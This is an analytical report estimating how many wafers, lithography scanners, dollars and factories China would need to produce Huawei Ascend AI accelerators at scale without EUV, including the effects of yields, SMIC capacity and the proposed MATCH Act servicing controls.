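N is the number of dies, d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge would cut off. For a 300 mm wafer and the Ascend 950's 400 mm² logic die, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. It ignores the lanes the saw cuts between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer, so the real number is probably a little lower.

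At a 50% yield, the rest of the calculation runs as follows:

1. About 71 of the 143 dies work.
2. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies, so a wafer gives about 36 accelerators.
3. Each accelerator has half the speed of an H100, so a wafer gives about 17.9 H100-equivalents.
4. One million H100-equivalents a year therefore take 56,000 wafers, or about 4,700 a month.
5. Nvidia's estimated 23 million take 1.29 million wafers, or about 107,000 a month.

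This is a generous case. At the defect density of SMIC's older process the yield would be about 35%, and 20% is quite possible. The table also allows for the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, and its last two columns follow from one formula:

wafers a month = yearly target ÷ (12 × N × die yield × packaging yield × 0.25)

The 0.25 is the speed of one logic die in H100-equivalents.

| Process | Die yield | H100-equivalents per wafer before packaging loss | After packaging loss | Wafers a month for 1 million | Wafers a month for 23 million |
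|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 50% | 17.9 | 14.3 | 5,800 | 134,000 |
| N+3 | 35% | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8,300 | 191,000 |
| N+3 | 20% | 7.2 | 5.7 | 14,600 | 335,000 |
| 5nm-class | 50% | 22.3 | 17.8 | 4,700 | 108,000 |
| 5nm-class | 35% | 15.6 | 12.5 | 6,700 | 154,000 |
| 5nm-class | 20% | 8.9 | 7.1 | 11,700 | 269,000 |

The second row is the middle case, in which each wafer yields 20 accelerators, or ten H100-equivalents. At that rate, matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take 2.3 million wafers a year. McGuire's figure of 11 million is higher mainly because he estimated what it would take to match Nvidia's 2027 output.

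### What a 5nm-class process would add

SMIC has no 5nm-class process in mass production that is as dense as TSMC's. STEEL Team and colleagues estimated that a successor to SMIC's N+3 could fit about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's N5 and 21.5% denser than N+3. If the whole Ascend 950 design shrank in proportion, each logic die would measure 329 mm² and a wafer would hold 178 of them. Real designs shrink less, because on-chip memory is harder to shrink than logic.

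A fall in yield could easily cancel the gain. If N+3 yields 35%, the denser process gives more working dies only if it yields more than 28%. The consultant Sam Wang estimates that SMIC's 5nm-class yields are about ten percentage points below its 7nm-class yields. A drop of that size from 35% would make the denser process give fewer working dies.

Each wafer would also take longer to print. STEEL Team and colleagues expect the new process to need quadruple patterning for M2, and probably M1, where N+3 uses double patterning. Epoch AI thinks the first Ascend chip made on the new process will be the 970, due in late 2028, so the lower half of the table is mostly irrelevant to China before then.

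### Filling one very large data centre

A government might care more about whether it could equip a single site to train the largest models than about yearly totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on older Ascend 910B and 910C chips, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimates that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures imply that Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

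That figure fits the trend reasonably well. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Extending the trend to November 2026 gives about 1.6 million.

In the middle case, making enough chips to fill a site the size of Colossus 2 takes about 120,000 wafers. That is two months of SMIC's entire advanced output if it can start 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or six months if it can start only 20,000. Either is possible for a state willing to make other customers wait, though frontier sites would keep getting bigger.

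Huawei's own plans are smaller. *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a cluster of 64 linked supernodes rated at 524 quintillion 8-bit calculations a second, equivalent to about 265,000 H100s. Its logic dies would take only about 26,000 wafers. But the cluster needs about 524,000 Ascend 950DTs, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei will have enough fast memory for only about 320,000 in 2026.

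### How many advanced wafers China can start

SMIC doesn't label any of its factories as advanced, so outsiders have to estimate its capacity at 7nm and below. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

Two people briefed on China's plans gave a much lower number in early 2026. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and aimed to make 100,000 within one to two years. One of the two people also mentioned a goal of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

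The estimates may measure different things. Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, while Nikkei Asia's sources spoke of output, which is lower if some lines are still starting up. A note from the bank UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware, gives 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000–60,000 or more for 2026, but these figures cover everything from 28nm down. Tom's Hardware concludes that SMIC's 7nm-class capacity must be considerably smaller. However, UBS calls its figures "capacity expansion", so they may be additions rather than totals.

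The table shows what each figure would mean if every advanced wafer went to the Ascend 950.

| Advanced wafers a month | Origin of the figure | H100-equivalents a year at 35% yield | At 20% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nikkei Asia, upper limit for early 2026 | 2.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 60,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2026 | 7.2 million | 4.1 million |
| 80,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2027 | 9.6 million | 5.5 million |
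| 100,000 | Nikkei Asia, Chinese target | 12 million | 6.9 million |

In every row, China could reach the lower threshold of one million but not Nvidia's 23 million. Even a 50% yield on 100,000 wafers a month would give only 17 million. Meeting the 2030 goal would more than match Nvidia's 2026 output, but Nvidia will probably be making far more by then.

The timing of the Chinese target looks doubtful. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in two years means adding 10,000 every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC added 8,000 across all its 300 mm processes, most of which are not advanced, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that equipment restrictions made very fast expansion difficult.

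Other factories would have to provide much of the growth. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now reportedly make 7nm-class chips, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts its expected output at only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. STEEL Team and colleagues say the government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and its sister company HLMC.

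Huawei's own network of factories could matter more. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these plants could together outproduce SMIC as early as 2026, but that now looks premature. Nikkei Asia describes the Huawei-linked company PengXinWei as a base for research and pilot lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as still aiming to make chips below 10nm. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says that two dedicated Huawei plants could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines, but only once they are fully running.

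New capacity also takes a long time to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, while similar TSMC processes take about three. Most accelerators that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore started as wafers between May 2025 and April 2026, when capacity was smaller. A factory that opens in mid-2026 adds almost nothing to that year's supply.

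### Who else needs the wafers

Huawei's accelerators share SMIC's advanced lines with its phone processors and with other companies' AI chips. Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers pursuing SMIC's 7nm-class capacity. The largest claims can be roughly converted into wafers:

| Product | Yearly volume | Finished chips per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 20 | 4,500 |
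| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 6.4 | 5,600 |
| Huawei phone processors | 30 million | 320 | 7,800 |
| Cambricon accelerators | 500,000 | 12.8 | 3,300 |

The Ascend volumes are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, and the 910C row assumes that SMIC makes all the dies. The phone volume is illustrative because Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. Cambricon's 500,000 is a target, up from 142,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. The Cambricon row assumes that each accelerator uses one die, the same size as a 910C die and with the same 20% yield.

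These four products add up to about 21,000 wafers a month. That is slightly more than Nikkei Asia's figure for the whole country, but only about a third of the 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. Idle equipment doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, because SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and aims to keep about 5% free for research. Either yields are well below those in the table, or the other designers get a lot of wafers, or SMIC's advanced capacity is smaller than 60,000. This is only a rough check, because utilisation across the whole company is weak evidence about its advanced lines.

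If SMIC used the 7,800 wafers a month that now go to phone processors for the Ascend 950 instead, it could make about 940,000 more H100-equivalents a year, nearly enough to reach the lower threshold on their own. But Tom's Hardware points out that demand for phone chips from these lines has risen since Huawei returned to selling 5G handsets.

TrendForce (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were already rationing SMIC's output and steering it towards Huawei. Nikkei Asia's sources say that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer receives. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip division T-Head, Sugon, and smaller companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX. The state could therefore order SMIC to make more Ascend chips, but much of the increase would use wafers that would otherwise go to other Chinese AI chips.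 TrendForce expects the competition for N+2 wafers to hold back Cambricon in particular.

Tighter export controls could increase demand for SMIC's wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to order its networking chips and data centre processors from TSMC. If TSMC stopped making these chips, SMIC would have to make them on the same production lines as Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

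Demand is unlikely to ease soon. The price of the Ascend 950PR, the version with slower memory, has reportedly risen by about 20%. SMIC expects supply to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Saif Khan, a former American export-control official, told the Wall Street Journal that China would fall short of its own demand even if it made five times as many chips as estimated.

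### What moves the answer most

The choice of target changes the number of wafers needed by a factor of 23, far more than any assumption about production. Yield has the next largest effect. Raising it from 20% to 50% cuts the wafers needed by 60%, while eliminating packaging losses would save 20% and moving to a 5nm-class process would save at most another 20%.

The two estimates of 2026 capacity differ threefold, and the share of wafers that goes to AI chips could vary by about as much. No combination of these values would make parity with Nvidia possible, but a bad one could put even one million H100-equivalents out of reach. If the older process's defect density doubled, yield would be 12%, and making that many would take 24,000 wafers a month, more than the whole country was making by Nikkei Asia's account.

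All these figures also rest on peak arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but warns against relying on it alone. A model repeatedly reads its stored parameters as it generates text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950DT's memory about as fast as an H100's. For generating text, one 950DT is therefore equivalent to roughly one H100 instead of half of one, and the middle case falls from 8,300 wafers a month to about 4,200.

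The 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's expected 2026 volume, has 40% of the 950DT's memory speed. By the same measure, the chip would need about 10,400 wafers a month. Huawei designed it mainly for reading a user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

Software can matter more than any manufacturing input. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of an Nvidia system that produced 1,920 tokens a second per processor with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Huawei's largest supernodes send data between distant chips over shared links that can become congested. If the share of rated speed that Ascend chips reach in practice were 70% of the share Nvidia chips reach, the middle case for one million H100-equivalents would rise to about 11,900 wafers a month.

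## Whether China has enough lithography machines

China has far more immersion scanners than it needs to make one million H100-equivalents a year. That would take between 5 and 13 scanners, and Chinese factories hold an estimated 350. Even matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take fewer than 350, though many of them would have to come from factories that make memory and older chips. The greater risk is that China won't be able to keep the scanners running. ASML still maintains them, and in December 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill that could make it stop.

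### How many scanners China holds

ASML doesn't publish how many of its machines are in China. Fedasiuk and Torres of AEI put the number at "several hundred", and the lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein estimated 350.

Sales figures provide a check. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives the share of ASML's immersion scanners that went to China each year. The committee obtained data for the report from ASML and four other toolmakers. ASML's accounts give the worldwide totals.

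| Year | Immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide | Share sold to China | Scanners sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | about 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | about 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | about 90 |

China therefore bought nearly 170 in three years. McGuire's figure of 15–20 for 2021 brings the total to about 185. For the estimate of 350 to be right, China must have acquired another 165 before 2021 and after 2024, including any from Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitor. That is plausible because China kept buying after 2024. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports that China accounted for 36% of ASML's system sales by value in the last quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026.

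Most of the recent purchases are older models. Chinese orders for the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero after the Dutch restrictions of late 2023, according to the House committee. Orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If deliveries followed orders, almost all of the 90 scanners sold in 2024 were NXT:1980i machines, as were 30 to 35 of the 56 sold in 2023. The other 20 to 25 sold in 2023 would be newer machines that meet ASML's alignment requirement for 5nm-class chips.

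It is harder to establish who owns the scanners. The committee names five restricted Chinese companies that were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three companies it links to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn). It doesn't say how many scanners each one bought.

### Why the total overstates capacity for AI chips

Many of these scanners don't print advanced logic. Memory makers such as YMTC and CXMT use the same machines, as do factories making 28nm chips for cars and appliances. Some of the scanners sold to China may be in foreign-owned plants.

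Sales figures give a rough idea of the split. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already under American restrictions, about a quarter of its sales to China. That understates the share, because Washington didn't restrict SwaySure, PST and SiEn until December. Across four of the five toolmakers, companies on the American lists by February 2025 accounted for 45% of revenue from China in 2022–2024. Those lists include memory makers, so the share for advanced logic is smaller.

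However, the committee argues that Chinese companies cooperate to get around controls on individual buyers, and that a factory can divert equipment it bought for older chips. A state could order such transfers openly. But taking scanners from CXMT would be counterproductive, because China needs CXMT's memory chips for the same accelerators.

Scanners in 28nm factories would be easier to spare. If the densest layers take six exposures, as van den Brink counts, a factory starting 100,000 28nm wafers a month needs only about six immersion scanners for those layers.

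### How many scanners the wafers need

In the earlier worked case, every 10,000 wafers a month require 5.1 scanners at 50 immersion exposures per wafer, or 8.7 at 85. The table applies both figures to the wafer totals for the Ascend 950 and rounds up.

| Production | Wafers a month | Scanners at 50 exposures | Scanners at 85 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents a year, 35% yield | 8,300 | 5 | 8 |
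| 1 million H100-equivalents a year, 20% yield | 14,600 | 8 | 13 |
| SMIC's 2026 advanced capacity, as estimated by Patel and colleagues | 60,000 | 31 | 53 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output, 35% yield | 191,000 | 98 | 167 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output, 20% yield | 335,000 | 172 | 293 |
| Nvidia's 2027 output, as estimated by McGuire | 917,000 | 471 | 800 |

China has enough scanners to make one million H100-equivalents. Even if each scanner exposed only half as many wafers as the formula assumes, China would need 10 to 26 of them, less than a tenth of its fleet.

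Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take between 28% and 84% of the estimated 350 machines. This is possible in theory, but in the worst case it would leave only 16% of the machines for memory and older chips. Meeting McGuire's estimate for 2027 would take more than 350 machines in either column.

These results also suggest that a shortage of scanners isn't limiting SMIC today. The 20,000 advanced wafers a month reported by Nikkei Asia would need 11 to 18 scanners, and the 90 that China bought in 2024 could print about 175,000 a month at 50 exposures per wafer. SMIC must therefore be short of something else, such as inspection equipment, finished factory space or engineers who can raise the yield. Fedasiuk and Torres are right that China has enough scanners for Huawei's plans, but additional scanners won't necessarily lead to more chips.

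China's purchases look partly like stockpiling. AEI notes that Dutch controls on the older immersion models came two years after the first American rules, which gave Chinese companies time to buy ahead. A government worried about losing access might accept idle scanners as insurance, whereas a commercial chipmaker would avoid paying for them.

### Upgrading the NXT:1980i

The NXT:1980i's main weakness is its alignment, which Chinese engineers are trying to improve. Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese factories have upgraded machines that they bought legally to make older chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the factories were fitting better wafer stages, lenses and sensors from the second-hand market.

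The stage carries the wafer under the lens, and the sensors find the marks left by earlier layers. Improving either can make alignment more accurate, and a faster stage also raises output. ASML's own improvements show the possible gain, since about five of its later NXT:1980Fi machines do the work of six of the original 1980Di.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted software that could unlock settings useful for multipatterning. According to AEI, Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools for making 7nm chips on older ASML equipment.

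A factory that upgrades a scanner with parts from several sources has to recalibrate the whole machine, and the errors may differ from one scanner to the next. Those differences matter for multipatterning because a wafer often passes through several scanners. But China already has more scanners than its advanced lines need, so it can keep the best ones for the densest layers and use the rest for easier work.

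### What servicing supplies

Owning a scanner is of little use if nobody can maintain it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes maintenance as constant work by full-time staff stationed inside the factories. It includes the following:

- Parts. Pumps, valves, sensors and wafer tables wear out. The water-handling system needs particular care, because a bubble or a stray particle under the lens can ruin an exposure.
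- Light sources. An excimer laser makes 193 nm light by sending electrical pulses through a gas mixture. The gas runs out and the laser's chamber wears down. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply most replacements.
- Calibration. The lens changes slightly as it heats up and ages, and the stage drifts. Engineers measure these errors and correct for them.
- Software. The scanner uses it to control the stage, lens and laser together, and to diagnose faults.

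Without this work, a scanner would probably lose accuracy before it stopped working. That would damage N+3's densest layers first, because they tolerate only about 5 nm of error, far less than a 28nm chip does. The scanner could still be useful for easier layers, so the supply of AI chips would fall sooner than the number of working machines.

### How fast output would fall without ASML

Estimates vary widely, and none is based on a measured failure rate. Patel and colleagues thought a broad ban on equipment and servicing could cripple Chinese factories within six months. Some experts in ChinaTalk's article expect the tools to stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the ban, says only that the ban could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years".

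Suppose that half of the working scanners fail in each fixed period and China can't repair them. The table shows how the failure rate affects how long China could match Nvidia's 2026 output or make one million H100-equivalents a year. The second, lower level appears twice, once for SMIC's advanced lines alone and once for the whole fleet.

| Time for half the scanners to fail | All 350 fall to the 98 needed to match Nvidia's 2026 output | The 31 on SMIC's advanced lines fall to 8 | All 350 fall to 8 |
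|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 years | 2 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 years | 5.5 years | 5.9 years | 16 years |

Eight scanners are enough to make one million H100-equivalents at a 20% yield, assuming 50 exposures per wafer. If China can move machines to its advanced lines, its large fleet could sustain that output for years, even if scanners fail often. It could sustain production on Nvidia's scale for much less time. Stripping broken scanners for parts would extend production in both cases.

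But the calculation assumes that machines fail independently. If they all depend on a laser part or a piece of software that China can't replace, they could stop at about the same time, and having 350 would help very little. The most obvious such part is the light source. ChinaTalk says that Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply replacements, and that unauthorised suppliers of other parts are common in the industry. It is uncertain how well the Chinese lasers would work in ASML's scanners.

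China already has many of the people it would need to maintain its lithography machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers locally, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay and keep working on the machines if their employers leave, probably for higher pay. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, and the House committee cites press reports that it is undergoing significant upgrades. But specialists from the Netherlands still handle some of the harder jobs, and local staff may not have access to all of ASML's knowledge.

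Since October 2022, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have been unable to service equipment at China's advanced factories. SMIC has nevertheless brought N+3 into production and expanded its advanced capacity. This weakens the prediction that factories would stop within months without servicing. It doesn't settle whether they could keep their lithography machines running, because Tokyo Electron and Chinese companies can replace much of the American etching and deposition equipment, but no Chinese company can yet replace ASML. According to ChinaTalk, a failure of the ASML machines might end Chinese advanced chipmaking for some years.

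A state that ignores cost can pay engineers several times their old salaries, buy parts through intermediaries, keep spare lasers in storage and take parts from one scanner to repair another. Money helps much less with replacing lens components, because they come only from Germany's Zeiss.

### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The MATCH Act would align Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. It was not law as of 8 December 2026, and its treatment of servicing has changed several times.

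The broadest version of U.S. Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026) was the one introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 April. It covered every immersion scanner, however accurate, and required officials to refuse licences for selling or servicing one anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned plants. It defined servicing to include remote help, training, software updates, calibration and sharing good maintenance practices. At advanced factories, and at any site connected to Huawei or SMIC, the ban extended to nearly all foreign equipment containing American technology.

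Two weeks later, the bill's sponsor prepared a narrower text. Freifeld reported for Reuters that it still banned sales of immersion scanners anywhere in China. Companies would still need a licence to service equipment at the listed factories, but officials would no longer have to refuse it. That would leave the decision to an administration that, as ChinaTalk notes, has made no substantive update to the chip controls since December 2024. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

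The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Senators then added a version to their defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The Senate's version would cut off servicing, and American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the measure, calls it stronger.

In early December, the chip measures appeared to clear their last obstacle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed them for the first time. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. But the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might need to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be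 postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for tighter controls of some kind.

Even if the bill passes in December, it will not take effect at once. The April text gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would impose its own. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, that period would end in late May 2027. Officials could extend it once by 90 days, to late August, if they certified that the delay was worth the risk that China would stockpile more equipment. The controls would expire after five years.

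The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its own licence rules already cover the 1980i and newer models, but *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) describes exports of immersion scanners to China as only partly restricted in practice. The Netherlands also allows ASML to service machines in China that it could no longer sell there.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, according to *Roundup* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Sjoerdsma planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the minister intends to ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if it passes anyway. Stan also notes that the Netherlands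 criticised American restrictions in 2023 and then adopted its own.

The United States can apply its rules to ASML, a Dutch company, because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, and ASML's scanners use lasers from Cymer, which is based in California. The US government could therefore block the parts even if the Dutch government refused to block the servicing.

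### Chinese-made immersion scanners

A domestic scanner would remove much of this risk. In October 2025, the House committee wrote that China had yet to produce a commercially viable immersion machine. Reuters reported in July 2026 that production had begun, with about five machines expected in 2026 and about 20 in 2027.

The companies involved are Shanghai Aishengna and Yuliangsheng. The House committee lists Yuliangsheng as a subsidiary of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that is owned by the Shenzhen city government and works closely with Huawei. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng prototype. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, it was designed for 28nm chips, and SMIC is trying to make 7nm and possibly 5nm chips with it by multipatterning.

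Press reports compare the machine with the NXT:1950i, an ASML design from 2008. The bank UBS estimates that volume production is two to five years away, and the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips has expressed doubts about the programme. The 20 machines planned for 2027 are fewer than a quarter of the roughly 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024.

For a buyer who ignores cost, though, even poor machines would be worth having. ASML rates the NXT:1950i at 175 wafers an hour. The first row of the table shows the case where the Chinese scanners reach the same share of that speed as the scanner in the worked case and run for 650 hours a month. All the rows are based on 25 machines and 50 exposures per wafer.

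| Performance of the Chinese scanner | Exposures per machine each month | Wafers a month from 25 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the NXT:1950i | 62,000 | 31,000 |
| Same speed, half the working hours | 31,000 | 15,500 |
| Half the speed and half the working hours | 15,500 | 7,800 |

In the bottom row, the scanners work only 45% of the time, while ASML reports that its NXT:1980Di is available more than 97% of the time. Even so, 25 of these scanners could print almost enough wafers for one million H100-equivalents a year at a 35% yield. A commercial factory would reject them because idle scanners delay every other machine on the line, but a state could buy more of them and accept the delay.

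Poor accuracy is harder to compensate for. If a scanner prints a layer out of line and engineers notice before the etch, they can strip off the coating and print the layer again. Repeating one exposure in five would reduce output by only about a sixth. But repeating exposures doesn't help if the scanner can never align the layers closely enough, and no public figures show that the Chinese scanner can align N+3's densest layers that closely.

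A more realistic early use for the Chinese machines is easier work, such as printing 28nm chips or the less dense layers of advanced ones, which would free ASML scanners for the rest. Running at half the normal hours, 25 of the Chinese machines would replace about eight ASML machines. Eight is as many as China needs to make one million H100-equivalents at a 20% yield, though it would be a small addition to a fleet of 350.

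Domestic machines are therefore mainly useful as insurance. If ASML's scanners began to fail in 2027 or 2028, a few dozen domestic machines might keep some advanced production going. They would not help quickly, because the 20 planned for 2027 would be delivered over the year, factories would need time to adjust them, and an Ascend takes about eight months to make. More money may not speed this up much. The House committee reports that a SiCarrier subsidiary raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of its shares, and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use. The toolmakers still lack optics as good as those from Zeiss.

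China is also working on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A factory would then need machines that could run all day and print wafers accurately, and ASML took many years to get there from its first prototypes. The Chinese machine is unlikely to affect the supply of AI chips before the end of the decade.

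## What it takes in money, cleanroom space and electricity

China can afford to make one million H100-equivalents a year without EUV. At $20,000 a wafer, the logic silicon would cost between $2 billion and $3.5 billion, a small part of what the finished accelerators would sell for. China also has plenty of electricity for that output. Cleanroom space with working machines is harder to get, because a new factory takes years to build and each wafer then takes months to process.

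### The silicon in one accelerator

A wafer holds 143 Ascend 950 logic dies, and at a 20% yield about 29 of them work, enough for 14 accelerators with two dies each. At an illustrative price of $20,000 per wafer, the logic silicon in each accelerator costs about $1,400. If one package in five fails during assembly, the cost rises to about $1,750 per working accelerator.

Huawei doesn't publish a price for the Ascend 950DT, but Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable assumption. At that price, logic silicon is 7–9% of the total. The rest covers memory, packaging, testing, research and profit. The table shows the silicon cost at other wafer prices and yields, before packaging losses.

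| Die yield | Accelerators per wafer | $10,000 wafer | $20,000 wafer | $30,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | $280 | $560 | $840 |
| 35% | 25 | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| 20% | 14 | $700 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| 10% | 7 | $1,400 | $2,800 | $4,200 |
| 5% | 3.6 | $2,800 | $5,600 | $8,400 |

In the worst case here, a wafer costs $30,000 and 95% of the dies are scrapped, but the logic silicon still costs less than half of the selling price.

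The rumours about SMIC's 5nm-class process lead to a similar conclusion. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a claim that SMIC's wafers could cost 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good dies, which would make each good die 4.5 times as expensive. That would be ruinous for a company competing with TSMC's customers. But if TSMC's wafer costs $20,000 and yields 60%, it would add about $1,600 to the cost of a two-die accelerator, or 8% of the assumed price.

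The cost penalty is more noticeable for buyers of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. The two chips provide about the same memory speed per dollar.

High production costs are a weak obstacle when the product is an expensive accelerator and the customer has few alternatives. The factory time lost to scrapped dies matters much more.

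### SMIC's profits

SMIC's 2026 results show that a chipmaker can do well in a protected market. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $3.006 billion, up 36.1% from a year earlier. Net profit rose to 3.6 times its year-earlier level, more than the near-tripling James reported. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of production, was $760.6 million, or about 25% of revenue, according to Yicai Global (2026). In the third quarter, net profit rose 123.4% from a year earlier.

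It is much less clear that the 7nm-class lines make money. Ma reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed the strong third quarter to demand for AI-related power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which factories usually make on older processes. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of the quarter's revenue, and Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028. SMIC can therefore use profits from ordinary chips to support its advanced ones, whether or not the advanced ones make money.

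Expansion also reduces those profits, since a factory's machines start to depreciate before its engineers have learned to use them well. SMIC's net profit fell 24.9% to $203 million in the last quarter of 2025 because depreciation on new equipment had cut its gross margin to 19.2%, according to Caixin's *SMIC Revenue Rises as Profit Slips on Expansion Costs* (2026).

SMIC invested $7.33 billion in 2024, according to Dolphin Research, and expected to spend the same or slightly more in 2025 (Pan and Goh, *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*). Its 2025 revenue was about $9.3 billion, so it planned to invest nearly four dollars for every five it took in. Few private shareholders would accept that for long, but SMIC also has the state as an investor. The national chip investment fund, the Big Fund, became its third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China's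 Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

### The price of a factory

No Chinese company has published the cost of a 7nm-class factory, but two announced projects give a range. In 2021 SMIC planned to spend $2.35 billion on a Shenzhen factory making 40,000 wafers a month at 28nm and above, or about $0.6 billion per 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity. In 2020 TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion on an Arizona factory making 20,000 5nm-class wafers a month, or $6 billion for the same capacity.

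An N+3 factory should cost something in between. It needs many more machines than a 28nm factory, but it has no EUV scanners, and building in China is cheaper than building in Arizona. The middle column below assumes $3 billion per 10,000 wafers a month, and the table also shows the results if that figure is too high or too low. The starting point is 20,000 advanced wafers a month, Nikkei Asia's upper limit for China's output in early 2026.

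| Goal | Extra wafers a month | At $2 billion per 10,000 | At $3 billion | At $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's target of 100,000 a month | 80,000 | $16 billion | $24 billion | $48 billion |
| Nvidia's 2026 output, 35% yield | 171,000 | $34 billion | $51 billion | $103 billion |
| Nvidia's 2026 output, 20% yield | 315,000 | $63 billion | $95 billion | $189 billion |

The government set up the Big Fund's third round in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In the middle column, meeting China's target would cost half of that. The fund also has to support toolmakers, materials and memory, but it isn't the only source of public money. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Huawei alone had received about $30 billion in state funding in 2023.

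Running costs come on top. At $20,000 a wafer, a price that already includes the wear on the factory, 100,000 wafers a month cost $24 billion a year. Only part of that bill is the penalty for doing without EUV:

- If the wafers cost 30% more than EUV wafers, as imec's estimates imply, the difference is about $5.5 billion a year.
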